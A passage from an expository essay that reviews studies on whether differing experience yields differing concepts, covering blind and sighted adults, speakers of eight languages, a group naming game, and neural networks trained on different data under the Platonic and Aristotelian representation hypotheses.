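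In a 2019 study, Martí and colleagues looked for disagreement by asking people to choose between two opposites for cases such as dusk (day or night), a 17-year-old (adult or child) and a temperate day (hot or cold). After they excluded some unreliable participants, 93 people remained, half of whom judged common words and half political ones. The researchers asked about each case twice, in slightly different words, and people's two answers matched 86% of the time.

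The same kind of clustering produced about five variants of each word. The researchers chose cases they expected to divide people, so we can't infer much from their results about how often two people disagree in ordinary life. People also had to choose one of the two opposites even if they thought dusk was neither day nor night. But the study shows that people who agree about noon and midnight can differ consistently about the cases in between. The number of variants did not grow steadily as the researchers included more cases, though we might expect it to if everybody's category were unique.

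The two studies therefore support different parts of the argument for inevitable difference. People differ in their associations and judgments of similarity even for common animals, but they disagree about what a word applies to mainly in borderline cases. Neither study shows how much of this variation comes from what people have encountered.

### What blind people know about the way animals look

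Quine's colour-blind man learned to use "red" without seeing what other people see. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) made a more extreme comparison, between sighted adults and adults blind from birth. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, they gave 20 people from each group cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the cards by shape, skin texture and colour. Two people's sortings are similar if they put the same pairs of animals together. The table gives the correlations.

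| Sorted by | Blind group and sighted group | Typical sighted person and sighted group | Typical blind person and sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

The difference between typical blind and sighted people was too small to be statistically significant for shape, clear for texture and very large for colour. Sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together because they are white, but blind people formed no such groups.

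Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. A person who knows that a robin is a bird can infer its feathers, wings and rough shape, but not its colour. If blind people instead learned how animals look from sighted people's descriptions, we would expect them to know colour best, because it was the easiest to describe. Sighted people labelled their colour groups in a word or two and mostly used the same words, while their descriptions of shape were long and varied.

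The mistakes fit this explanation. In another task, nearly all the blind participants said that pigeons have feathers, but half said that hippos have fur and 30% said the same of elephants. This is a reasonable inference, since most mammals have fur. Over half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as most fish do, whereas three quarters of sighted participants said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, which misled the sighted participants. When participants had to pick the odd one out by shape from a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird.

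Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition* that what sighted people say does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If so, blind people may know little about these colours because what they hear is uninformative, rather than because they prefer to infer things.

### Colours that nobody in the group has seen

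People can understand colour without knowing the colours of particular things. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later study by Kim's group in which only half of 20 blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for a banana, compared with practically all of 19 sighted ones. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be the same colour, and thought two books less likely to match. They seemed to know that a fruit's colour is natural, that a stop sign needs a particular colour to work, and that a book's maker can choose any colour.

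The researchers also asked about unfamiliar objects on an imaginary island, such as green gems that the islanders used for power. Nobody in either group had seen these objects, so they could not answer from memory. Blind and sighted people again made similar predictions about whether another object of the same kind would be the same colour. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, says that talking to people conveys an understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about it.

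In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues found a similar result when they asked people how many colours a man-made object is likely to have. They compared objects of similar shape with different purposes, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. Both the 19 blind participants and the sighted participants expected more colours where colour helps an object do its job. A typical blind participant's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the average answers of a separate group of 40 sighted people, compared with 0.72 for a typical sighted participant.

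People's reasons suggest that they reached these similar answers in different ways. One sighted person said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful. One blind person said that such books are for children, and that colours catch a child's attention. This is close to the many-to-one case because different evidence leads to similar conclusions, although the conclusions are about an object's colours rather than whether it is a book.

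Blind and sighted people also share some associations. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 Dutch speakers who were blind from birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted ones, how strongly people experience 100 things through each sense. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average rating for sight was 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, which was not a significant difference. For touch, the blind group's average was clearly higher, at 3.35 against 2.74. But the question was about what *people* experience, so blind participants could rate sight highly because they know that other people see. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people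 do.

The differences are larger for things that people seldom touch. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) gave 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers six seconds to convey a word by gesture alone. Blind participants were as likely as sighted ones to produce a gesture for things people handle, such as a spoon, but less likely for animals or for things such as a bridge. When both groups listed the features of the same things, their lists had much in common but differed in the details, especially for animals.

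*Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* similarly reports that blind and sighted people differ more in judging how alike two birds or mammals are, such as a crow and a dove, than in judging how alike two places are, such as a swamp and a bay. Sighted people also differ from one another in how they judge animals. Those in industrialized societies rely heavily on looks, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on how animals behave and where they live.

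These studies are strong evidence against the idea that different experience must produce *very* different concepts. A blind person has never seen the animals that a sighted person has seen, yet both know that a pigeon has feathers and that an elephant is bigger than a cow. But the participants heard or read the animals' names, so they never had to decide whether something was an elephant. Kim and colleagues say their results suggest that blind and sighted people group animals into the same broad kinds, but add that they did not design the experiments to test this. We therefore know more about what the two groups believe about elephants than about whether they apply the word "elephant" to exactly the same things.

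### Speakers of eight languages

People who speak different languages have heard different words and usually live in different places. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 253 speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. Each participant made 2,691 ratings, judging how closely each of 207 basic concepts was associated with each of 13 aspects of experience, including colour, taste, sound, number and emotion.

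A pattern common to all the participants accounted for 65.78% of the variance in the ratings, while differences between languages accounted for only 4.20%. The other 30% or so includes differences between speakers of the same language, inconsistent answers and anything else that affected the ratings. Knowing which language a person speaks therefore helps little in predicting that person's ratings.

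The high figure for what people share depends partly on the questions. We can expect everyone to associate red with colour more than with taste, and every such rating adds to the agreement. Fu and colleagues also chose the 13 aspects because brain research suggests they are basic to human thought. Ratings on finer points, such as whether a seal is graceful, might have had much less in common. The ratings also don't measure extensions, since an Arabic speaker and a Korean speaker could both associate dogs strongly with sound and still disagree about whether a wolf-dog hybrid is a dog.

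The differences between languages were small, but speakers from places with similar climates gave more similar ratings, even after the analysis accounted for geography, culture and the history of the languages. Fu and colleagues found a similar effect of climate on how words occur together in texts, using the 29 languages for which they had complete data. This suggests that a community's experience affects what its words mean to its members. But the ratings covered only eight languages, which make 28 pairs, and places with similar climates may be alike in other ways that the analysis missed.

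Bilinguals provide another way to study the effect of experience. *Convergence in the Bilingual Lexicon* reports a study of how speakers of Dutch and French name objects. The researchers represented each object as a point, with similar objects close together, and found the centre of each named category. The centres of corresponding Dutch and French categories were closer together for bilinguals than for people who spoke only one of the languages, and the bilinguals' centres lay between those of the two monolingual groups. The study replicated earlier findings.

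This is better evidence of data dependence than the clusters of finch concepts, because we know something about how the groups' experience differed and because the researchers looked at which objects people gave each name. It also shows that different experience can make two categories *more* alike. Bilinguals have heard both Dutch and French speakers name objects, which draws their two categories together.

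### How strangers came to see the same crab

People can influence one another's categories as well as learn from the same world. *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, 2021) tested how this works with 1,480 people who played an online game. The researchers made a series of 1,500 shapes that changed gradually from one to the next, so the series had no natural dividing points.

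In each round of the game, two people saw the same three shapes. One, the speaker, also saw which shape was the target and typed a label of up to six characters. The other tried to find the target from the label. Each earned 10 cents if the choice was right and lost 1 cent if it was wrong. The shapes changed every time, so players could reuse a label only by applying it to a group of similar shapes. Some people played with the same partner throughout. Others belonged to groups of 6, 8, 24 or 50 and changed partners within the group.

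Separate pairs developed very different systems. On average, two pairs shared only 6% of all the labels they used, and they divided up the shapes in different places. Separate groups of 50 shared 50% of their labels, although no one had communicated with anyone in another group. These groups also divided up the shapes similarly. A statistical test found no difference between their divisions, though with only 15 groups it could have missed a small one.

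Larger groups are more predictable, even though more people suggest more labels. Guilbeault and colleagues explain this by the number of people who independently suggest the same label. They argue that a label spreads once about a quarter of a group has come up with it. To see why size matters, suppose 40% of people would call a certain shape "crab" without prompting, and the other 60% are evenly divided among twelve rarer labels.

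| Chance that at least a quarter of the group suggests it | Pair | Group of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| "Crab" | 64% | 99% |
| At least one of the rarer labels | 84% | less than 1 in 100,000 |

In a pair, one person is half of the group, so any label can catch on. In a group of 50, a label needs at least 13 people to suggest it before it can catch on, and only "crab" is common enough. Different pairs therefore adopt different labels, while almost every large group settles on "crab". Playing extra rounds only made the pairs more settled in their own systems.

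The researchers then tested whether most groups had called certain shapes "crab" simply because it was the best description. They ran six more games with groups of 24 and secretly trained 37% of the players to use rare labels, such as "sumo" for those shapes. In every game, the other players adopted the rare labels. A large group therefore settles on whatever label enough of its members already use, even if other people would have found a different one more natural.

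Communication made the separate groups alike only because their members started with similar habits. They were all native English speakers living in the United States, and enough of them thought of crabs when they saw the same shapes. Their experience before the game had differed, but not so much that "crab" was rare in one group and common in another.

### Why histories are not independent

The argument for inevitable difference starts from the fact that no two people have the same experience. But their experiences are related, because other people choose most of the labels they hear and do not choose them at random. Ruth hears a Dalmatian called a "dog" and Karl hears a terrier called a "dog", but both labels come from the same English usage.

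There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to say which of any five of the eight animals that differ in voice, coat and ears are dogs. If adults agree that a dog is an animal that barks, a child who meets those five will hear only one of the 32. Two children may meet different animals, but the labels they hear will never conflict. Speed and colleagues mention evidence that blind children hear much the same language as sighted ones, including words for things that people can only see. This may help explain why blind and sighted adults share so much.

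Corrections are especially useful because they usually come when a child has made a mistake. When Ruth's father told her that the pony was not a dog, he removed a difference between her category and his. If Karl's mother corrects him in the same way, the two children's categories become more alike, even though the children have never met.

Asking questions can bring children into closer agreement with far fewer labels, as in the case of the grey cards that adults call light or dark. Two children who had each heard the labels of 100 randomly chosen cards still disagreed about 0.75% of the scale on average. Suppose instead that each child hears about only one dark card and one light card, then asks ten questions, each about the shade halfway between the lightest shade that adults have called dark and the darkest that they have called light. Every answer halves the range in which the boundary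 can lie. After ten questions, when each child has heard twelve labels, that range is at most 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of the whole scale. The two children can therefore disagree about no more than that, even if their first two cards were quite different.

The calculation assumes that all adults put the boundary in the same place. If one child's parents put it at 0.48 and the other's put it at 0.52, careful questions will only help each child learn their own parents' boundary. Labov's participants disagreed about objects between cups and bowls, so a child who asked several of them about such an object would get conflicting answers.

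Correction also stops when nobody notices a difference. Someone will soon correct a child who calls a pony a dog. But people rarely ask one another whether a seal is more like a whale or a penguin, so differences in their answers go uncorrected. This may be why the finch study found so many variants, and why people greatly overestimated how many others would agree with them. Similarly, a blind person who believes that hippos have fur can talk about hippos for years before anyone notices the mistake. None of these studies measured how often people are corrected, so this explanation still needs testing.

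Separate communities can also develop different categories as their members correct one another. Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words* describes workshops that the neuroscientist Kris De Meyer runs for economists and climate scientists. Economists spend their careers calculating risks, so to them a risk is something people can put a number on. Climate scientists use the word for the harmful consequences of climate change, including some that nobody can calculate. When De Meyer asked participants what such terms meant, the two professions' answers did not overlap at all.

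De Meyer gave participants a purple lens to stand for the scientists' meaning of "risk" and a yellow one for the economists', and asked them to keep in mind which applied to whoever was speaking. Within two hours they had forgotten the difference. Professional training is a plausible cause of the two meanings, since each group has spent years among colleagues who use the word in one way. But people choose their professions, and those who become economists may already have thought differently about risk.

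### Measuring what one person has met

Blindness, language and profession are all differences between groups. But to find out whether Ruth's three Dalmatians affect her category, researchers would have to measure both the experience and the concepts of the same person. Petrenco and Günther (2026) explain in *Centroid analysis* that this is difficult because researchers have no record of all the language a participant has heard or read. They mention a study of 500 Reddit users that found differences in what words meant from one user's writing to another's. However, those posts record only what each user wrote, not the language they had heard or read before writing it.

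Measuring an individual's concepts is easier. Petrenco and Günther ask a person for several words that a target word, such as "dog", brings to mind. A language model represents each response as a point, with words of similar meaning close together, and the average of the points estimates that person's concept. They got their best results for individuals with at least eight responses. This method measures a person's associations, so researchers would still have to ask which animals the person counts as dogs.

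Cameras worn on infants' heads have recorded some of what they see. In such recordings, Ramirez and colleagues found that a few objects made up most of what each infant saw of a category. Images of the same cup were often very similar, but they could also differ greatly because the infant saw it upside down, half hidden or in another room. The researchers suggest that learning how one cup can vary in appearance may help an infant recognize other cups.

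To support this, they trained small image-recognition programs on sets of pictures that showed either a few objects very often or all the objects equally often. The programs that had seen many views of a few objects were slightly better at recognizing new objects. If infants learn similarly, two infants could learn much the same thing about cups from different cups, as the many-to-one reply requires.

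Nobody has yet shown that differences in everyday experience lead people to form different categories. Ramirez and colleagues did not test how the infants in their recordings sorted new objects, and they say the next step is to control what infants see and then measure how they generalize. The laboratory studies of cats, dogs and invented words have done this, but only for a few minutes of experience. To test the effect of everyday experience, researchers would need to record which dogs each child saw and what people called them, and later show all the children the same animals, including a few that adults find hard to classify.

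## Neural networks trained on different data

A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Researchers have a complete record of its training data, and they can train a second network of the same design, in the same way, on different data. This comes close to raising the same child twice, once among Dalmatians and once among terriers, which nobody can do. In the notation used earlier, researchers keep *f* fixed, replace *D* with *D′*, and see how much the result changes.

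### Two networks with no picture in common

Some of the clearest tests use diffusion models, networks that generate images. Engineers add random noise to pictures and train the network to guess the originals. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps until a new picture appears. Researchers can start two networks from the same noise and compare the pictures they produce.

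In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of face photographs, drew two sets with no picture in common, and trained one network on each. They repeated the experiment with sets of different sizes.

| Pictures in each set | What the two networks produced from the same noise |
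|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of pictures from their own sets |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training picture, but distorted in places |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical faces, unlike those in either set |

One way of learning therefore showed strong data dependence with small sets and came very close to the many-to-one case with large ones.

Two networks could agree in this way and both be wrong. To study the networks' inductive bias, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained some on artificial images for which they could work out the best way to remove noise. The networks came close to it, but they also kept some wave-like patterns that suit photographs and did not help here. Networks of the same design share this bias whatever images they are trained on, which makes it easier for them to agree.

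### What the two sets share

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained networks of two different designs on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. From the same noise, all four networks produced similar faces. A much simpler calculation, which uses only two facts about a set of pictures, already predicted much of the result. One fact is the average value of each pixel, and the other is how the pixels vary, separately and together. For a single pixel, the calculation is

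best guess = average + *v* / (*v* + *s*) × (noisy value − average)

Here *v* is the variance of the pixel across the training pictures and *s* is the variance of the noise. If *v* and *s* are equal, the best guess is halfway between the average and the noisy value, so an average of 0.5 and a noisy value of 0.9 give a guess of 0.7. Any two sets of pictures with the same averages and variances give the same guesses, even if they have no picture in common. The children who compared average temperatures to decide on "coat weather" could agree for the same reason.

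If this explanation is right, networks should agree less when their training sets differ in these statistics. Wang and colleagues tested this by ranking faces along one of the main ways the pictures vary and taking 3,000 each from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. Networks trained on these sets produced "markedly less consistent" pictures than networks trained on random sets of the same size. The same happened with sets of 10,000. Two large random samples of faces have nearly the same averages, but a child who has seen only Dalmatians has not seen a random sample of dogs.

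The simple calculation based on the averages and variation greatly underestimated how much the networks differed from one another. It also only roughly predicted which starting noise would lead to the most disagreement (the correlation was 0.33 for one design trained on 30,000 faces).

Networks also need more data to agree on fine detail. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, trained pairs of networks on separate sets of 100,000 faces. They added various amounts of noise to real photographs and compared the directions in which the two networks changed each picture, scoring 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. The similarity was high with heavy noise but only 0.55 with the least noise they tested, although the finished pictures still looked alike. It fell towards 0 for networks trained on 1,000 faces or fewer.

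The networks were also inaccurate at this scale, which left them more room to differ. When a photograph had very little noise, a network trained on 100,000 faces moved it further from the original. The only real images Pavlova and Wei used were of faces, so other kinds of picture might give different figures.

### From pictures to categories

Diffusion models learn a distribution (how probable different pictures are) rather than categories. None of these experiments tested whether a network could tell if a picture showed a face.

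We can turn a distribution into a category by adding a rule, such as counting anything that is not too unusual as a member. Suppose cups average 10 centimetres in height, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. One program estimates the average as 10.0 and another as 10.1, and each counts anything within 2 centimetres of its own average as a cup. They disagree about heights between 8.0 and 8.1 centimetres and between 12.0 and 12.1. These ranges contain about 1% of cups. Two programs with nearly the same distribution can therefore have nearly the same category, and their disagreements will be about items that are rare in both programs' data.

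The experiments with faces do not refute premise 2a, that different experience always produces different categories, because nearly identical pictures are still different. But they make it hard to argue that learners with no examples in common must form very different categories. With enough examples from the same source, which ones a learner sees can make very little difference, though this may not apply to Ruth, who has met only three dogs.

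### Networks that differ in data and design

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis because the networks would be approaching a shared representation of the reality behind their data, somewhat like Plato's ideal forms.

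To test such a claim, researchers compare the patterns of activity inside different networks, as Laakso and Cottrell did. Suppose two networks each arrange six things along a line:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | dog | wolf | car | truck | apple | pear |
| Network B | dog | wolf | apple | pear | car | truck |

Whether A and B are similar depends on the measure.

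| Measure | What it compares | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Which items are closest to each item | 100% (with one neighbour each) |
| Spanning-tree overlap | Which links make up the shortest network that joins all the items | 60% (3 links of 5) |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | The similarities between all pairs of items | 0.26 |

CKA scores the similarity of each pair of items relative to the average item, then measures how well the two networks' scores match, from 0 to 1. Like Laakso and Cottrell's correlation between distances, it depends on the whole arrangement of items. A and B group the same things together, but B puts fruit between animals and vehicles, while A puts vehicles between animals and fruit.

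Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from comparing nearest neighbours. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to image networks and the captions to language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the image networks, but the overlap was still small. For one pair of networks that later researchers tested in the same way, it was 0.135, or between one and two neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

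Researchers in other fields have found similar agreement. Kakar's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a comparison of seven networks that predict how atoms behave in materials. The researchers described each arrangement of atoms by relating it to a common set of reference arrangements. Despite differences in design and data, the networks organized the arrangements in very similar ways and preserved trends from the periodic table. But all seven do much the same task, so this result also fits the weaker hypothesis that similar learners under similar pressures form similar concepts.

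### How much agreement is due to chance

Even unrelated networks can get a similarity score above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons, both of which inflate the scores of large networks. First, for a fixed number of items, the CKA between unrelated networks rises with the number of units in each layer. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score by luck.

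Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, and calculate the best score again. After many shuffles, they find a threshold that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time, and treat it as the new zero:

corrected score = (original score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold count as zero. If the original score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

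Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image networks and language models. Before the correction, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in CKA with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near which, but not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) gives the example that cars end up near other cars and animals near other animals, even when the larger arrangement differs.

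The Aristotelian hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, since networks that agree on every distance must also agree on neighbours. The weaker hypothesis may be enough for networks to share categories. Networks A and B could both learn the categories "animal", "vehicle" and "fruit" by grouping neighbours, despite their low CKA.

### Broad categories and fine detail

With only 1,024 items, two networks may pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with far larger collections. Given a picture of a car and millions of alternatives, an image network may pick another car in the same pose, while a language model picks a different but also sensible neighbour, a caption about the same model of car.

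When the collection grew to 15 million items, the overlap between image and language networks' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement in the larger collections, so collection size cannot fully explain the drop. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, the agreement between image and language networks stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of network agree on broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

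A second test used photographs from 1,000 labelled classes and long written descriptions of them. Agreement between image and language networks was highest, at 0.75, when the researchers kept only the three main ways each network's patterns varied, and fell to 0.55 when they added the rest. More detailed descriptions raised agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing information in the descriptions does not fully explain the remaining disagreement.

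Another result from the same test gives less support to a sharp contrast between broad and fine distinctions. Relative to agreement among image networks, agreement between image and language networks fell short by similar amounts at both levels. For distances between whole classes, the correlation between image and language networks was 0.79, about 84% of the correlation for the least similar pair of image networks. Within classes, agreement between image and language networks was 77% to 85% of that among image networks.

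Koepke and colleagues also asked whether language models keep becoming more like image networks as they become more capable. They tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia items. Recent models no longer followed the upward trend when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when it was measured by two older tests of language ability.

If the conclusion about broad categories is right, the networks resemble two people who agree about which mornings are coat weather but not about which are the most typical examples of it. The comparison is loose because none of these scores measures which items a category includes. Two networks could give every item the same neighbours and still put a category's boundary in different places.

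### Whether overall arrangement converges

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) replied that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore used spanning trees, which connect the whole collection but can be compared by their links alone, ignoring length. After the same correction for chance, spanning-tree overlap generally rose with the networks' capability, as nearest-neighbour overlap did.

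They then gave less weight to a shared link if its length differed between the two networks. On their most lenient setting, a link that is 10% longer in one network than in the other counts for 0.91 of a full match. On the next setting it counts for 0.39, and on the one after that for almost nothing. Across these three settings, the average scores for both neighbours and trees fell to about 85%, then less than 40%, then less than 6% of their original values.

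Stricter settings are bound to lower the scores, but the rise in scores with capability also flattened, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are linked, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

In October, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) questioned how much spanning trees add to nearest-neighbour comparisons. If no two distances are equal, the shortest spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. The three links that networks A and B share are of this kind, joining dog to wolf, car to truck and apple to pear. In the networks that Shi and colleagues studied, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. A high spanning-tree score therefore mostly repeats the information in the nearest-neighbour score and is weak evidence of global agreement.

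Shi and colleagues also dispute the evidence *against* global agreement. In the correction for chance, the layers with the highest chance scores tend to set the threshold. If those scores rise with network size faster than the real scores do, the correction can remove a genuine trend or even reverse it. In one family of language models, the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after the correction. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that whether networks converge globally remains an open question.

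The evidence is too fragile to settle the question. Two of the four model families had only three sizes each, so a correlation with size means little. The direction of the trend also depended on how the researchers prepared the data. At a fixed middle layer of another family, the correlation between size and CKA was 0.70 with the original preparation and −1.00 with a simpler one.

Shi and colleagues disagree less with Koepke and colleagues about fine detail than it may seem. They note that an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a large collection than in a small one, so the larger test measures agreement on finer distinctions. They attribute the fall in overlap at least partly to this. But when they enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical overlap between image and language networks fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap between copies of one language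 model trained from different random starts hardly changed. Image and language networks therefore do agree less on finer distinctions.

### Learning more tasks

Training tasks can also affect how similar two networks become. Huh and colleagues suggested that as the number of tasks grows, fewer representations are good enough for all of them, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer ways to differ. For example, a network that only has to identify which of two cities is further north needs just their latitudes, but one that also has to give distances needs something more like a map.

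Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this idea with 5,075 real cities. The networks were given only code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as how far apart two cities are or whether two lines between cities cross. They never received the cities' coordinates. There were seven kinds of question, and Park trained separate networks on one, two or three of them.

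Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently. Networks trained on two tasks each were much more alike, even when they shared no task. Average similarity, measured by CKA, levelled off at about 0.85 for two and three tasks in most of the layers Park measured. A network trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in what looked like a map of the world.

Here the training data differed in kind, not just in the examples chosen. The networks could still converge because every answer depended on the same coordinates. All the networks had the same design, so the experiment does not show whether more tasks would make different kinds of learner converge.

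A network with a good map could not always add new cities to it. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and taught them to the seven-task network mainly through one kind of question. The network could not use the new cities for the other tasks when that question was about distance, but it improved on all of them when the question was about angles. How a learner learns about a new item may therefore affect what it can do with that item, even if it already has a well-organized representation of the old ones.

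### The same data and different starting points

Networks trained on the same data can also differ. Engineers usually give a network's connections random strengths before training, and traces of these starting values can remain afterwards. Doubling the outputs of one layer and halving the strengths of the connections that follow doesn't change a network's answers, so many different internal arrangements can produce identical behaviour.

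Shi and colleagues studied this in a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained pairs of these networks with different random starts and separate samples of data. Without a constraint on connection strength, none of the 48 pairs met their standard for agreement on distances, even with the largest samples. When they added a common penalty for strong connections, pairs agreed reliably once each network had at least 4,096 examples.

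Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found a similar effect in sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to certain pieces of text. A feature is closer to a category than a generated face is, because we can list the pieces of text it responds to.

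Paulo and Belrose trained these tools on the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if they could match it closely with one from the other run. For the language model Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30% of their features. For a much smaller model, two runs shared 42%, and about 35% of features appeared in only one of nine runs. In one comparison, both runs had a feature for adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes", but only one had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

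Some other designs of the tool shared more features, and longer training also increased the overlap. But the data were identical, so all of the differences came from the random start, which is part of how a learner learns and not part of its experience. If a researcher trained two such tools on different texts and they shared 30% of their features, the other 70% would not be evidence that the texts had caused the difference.
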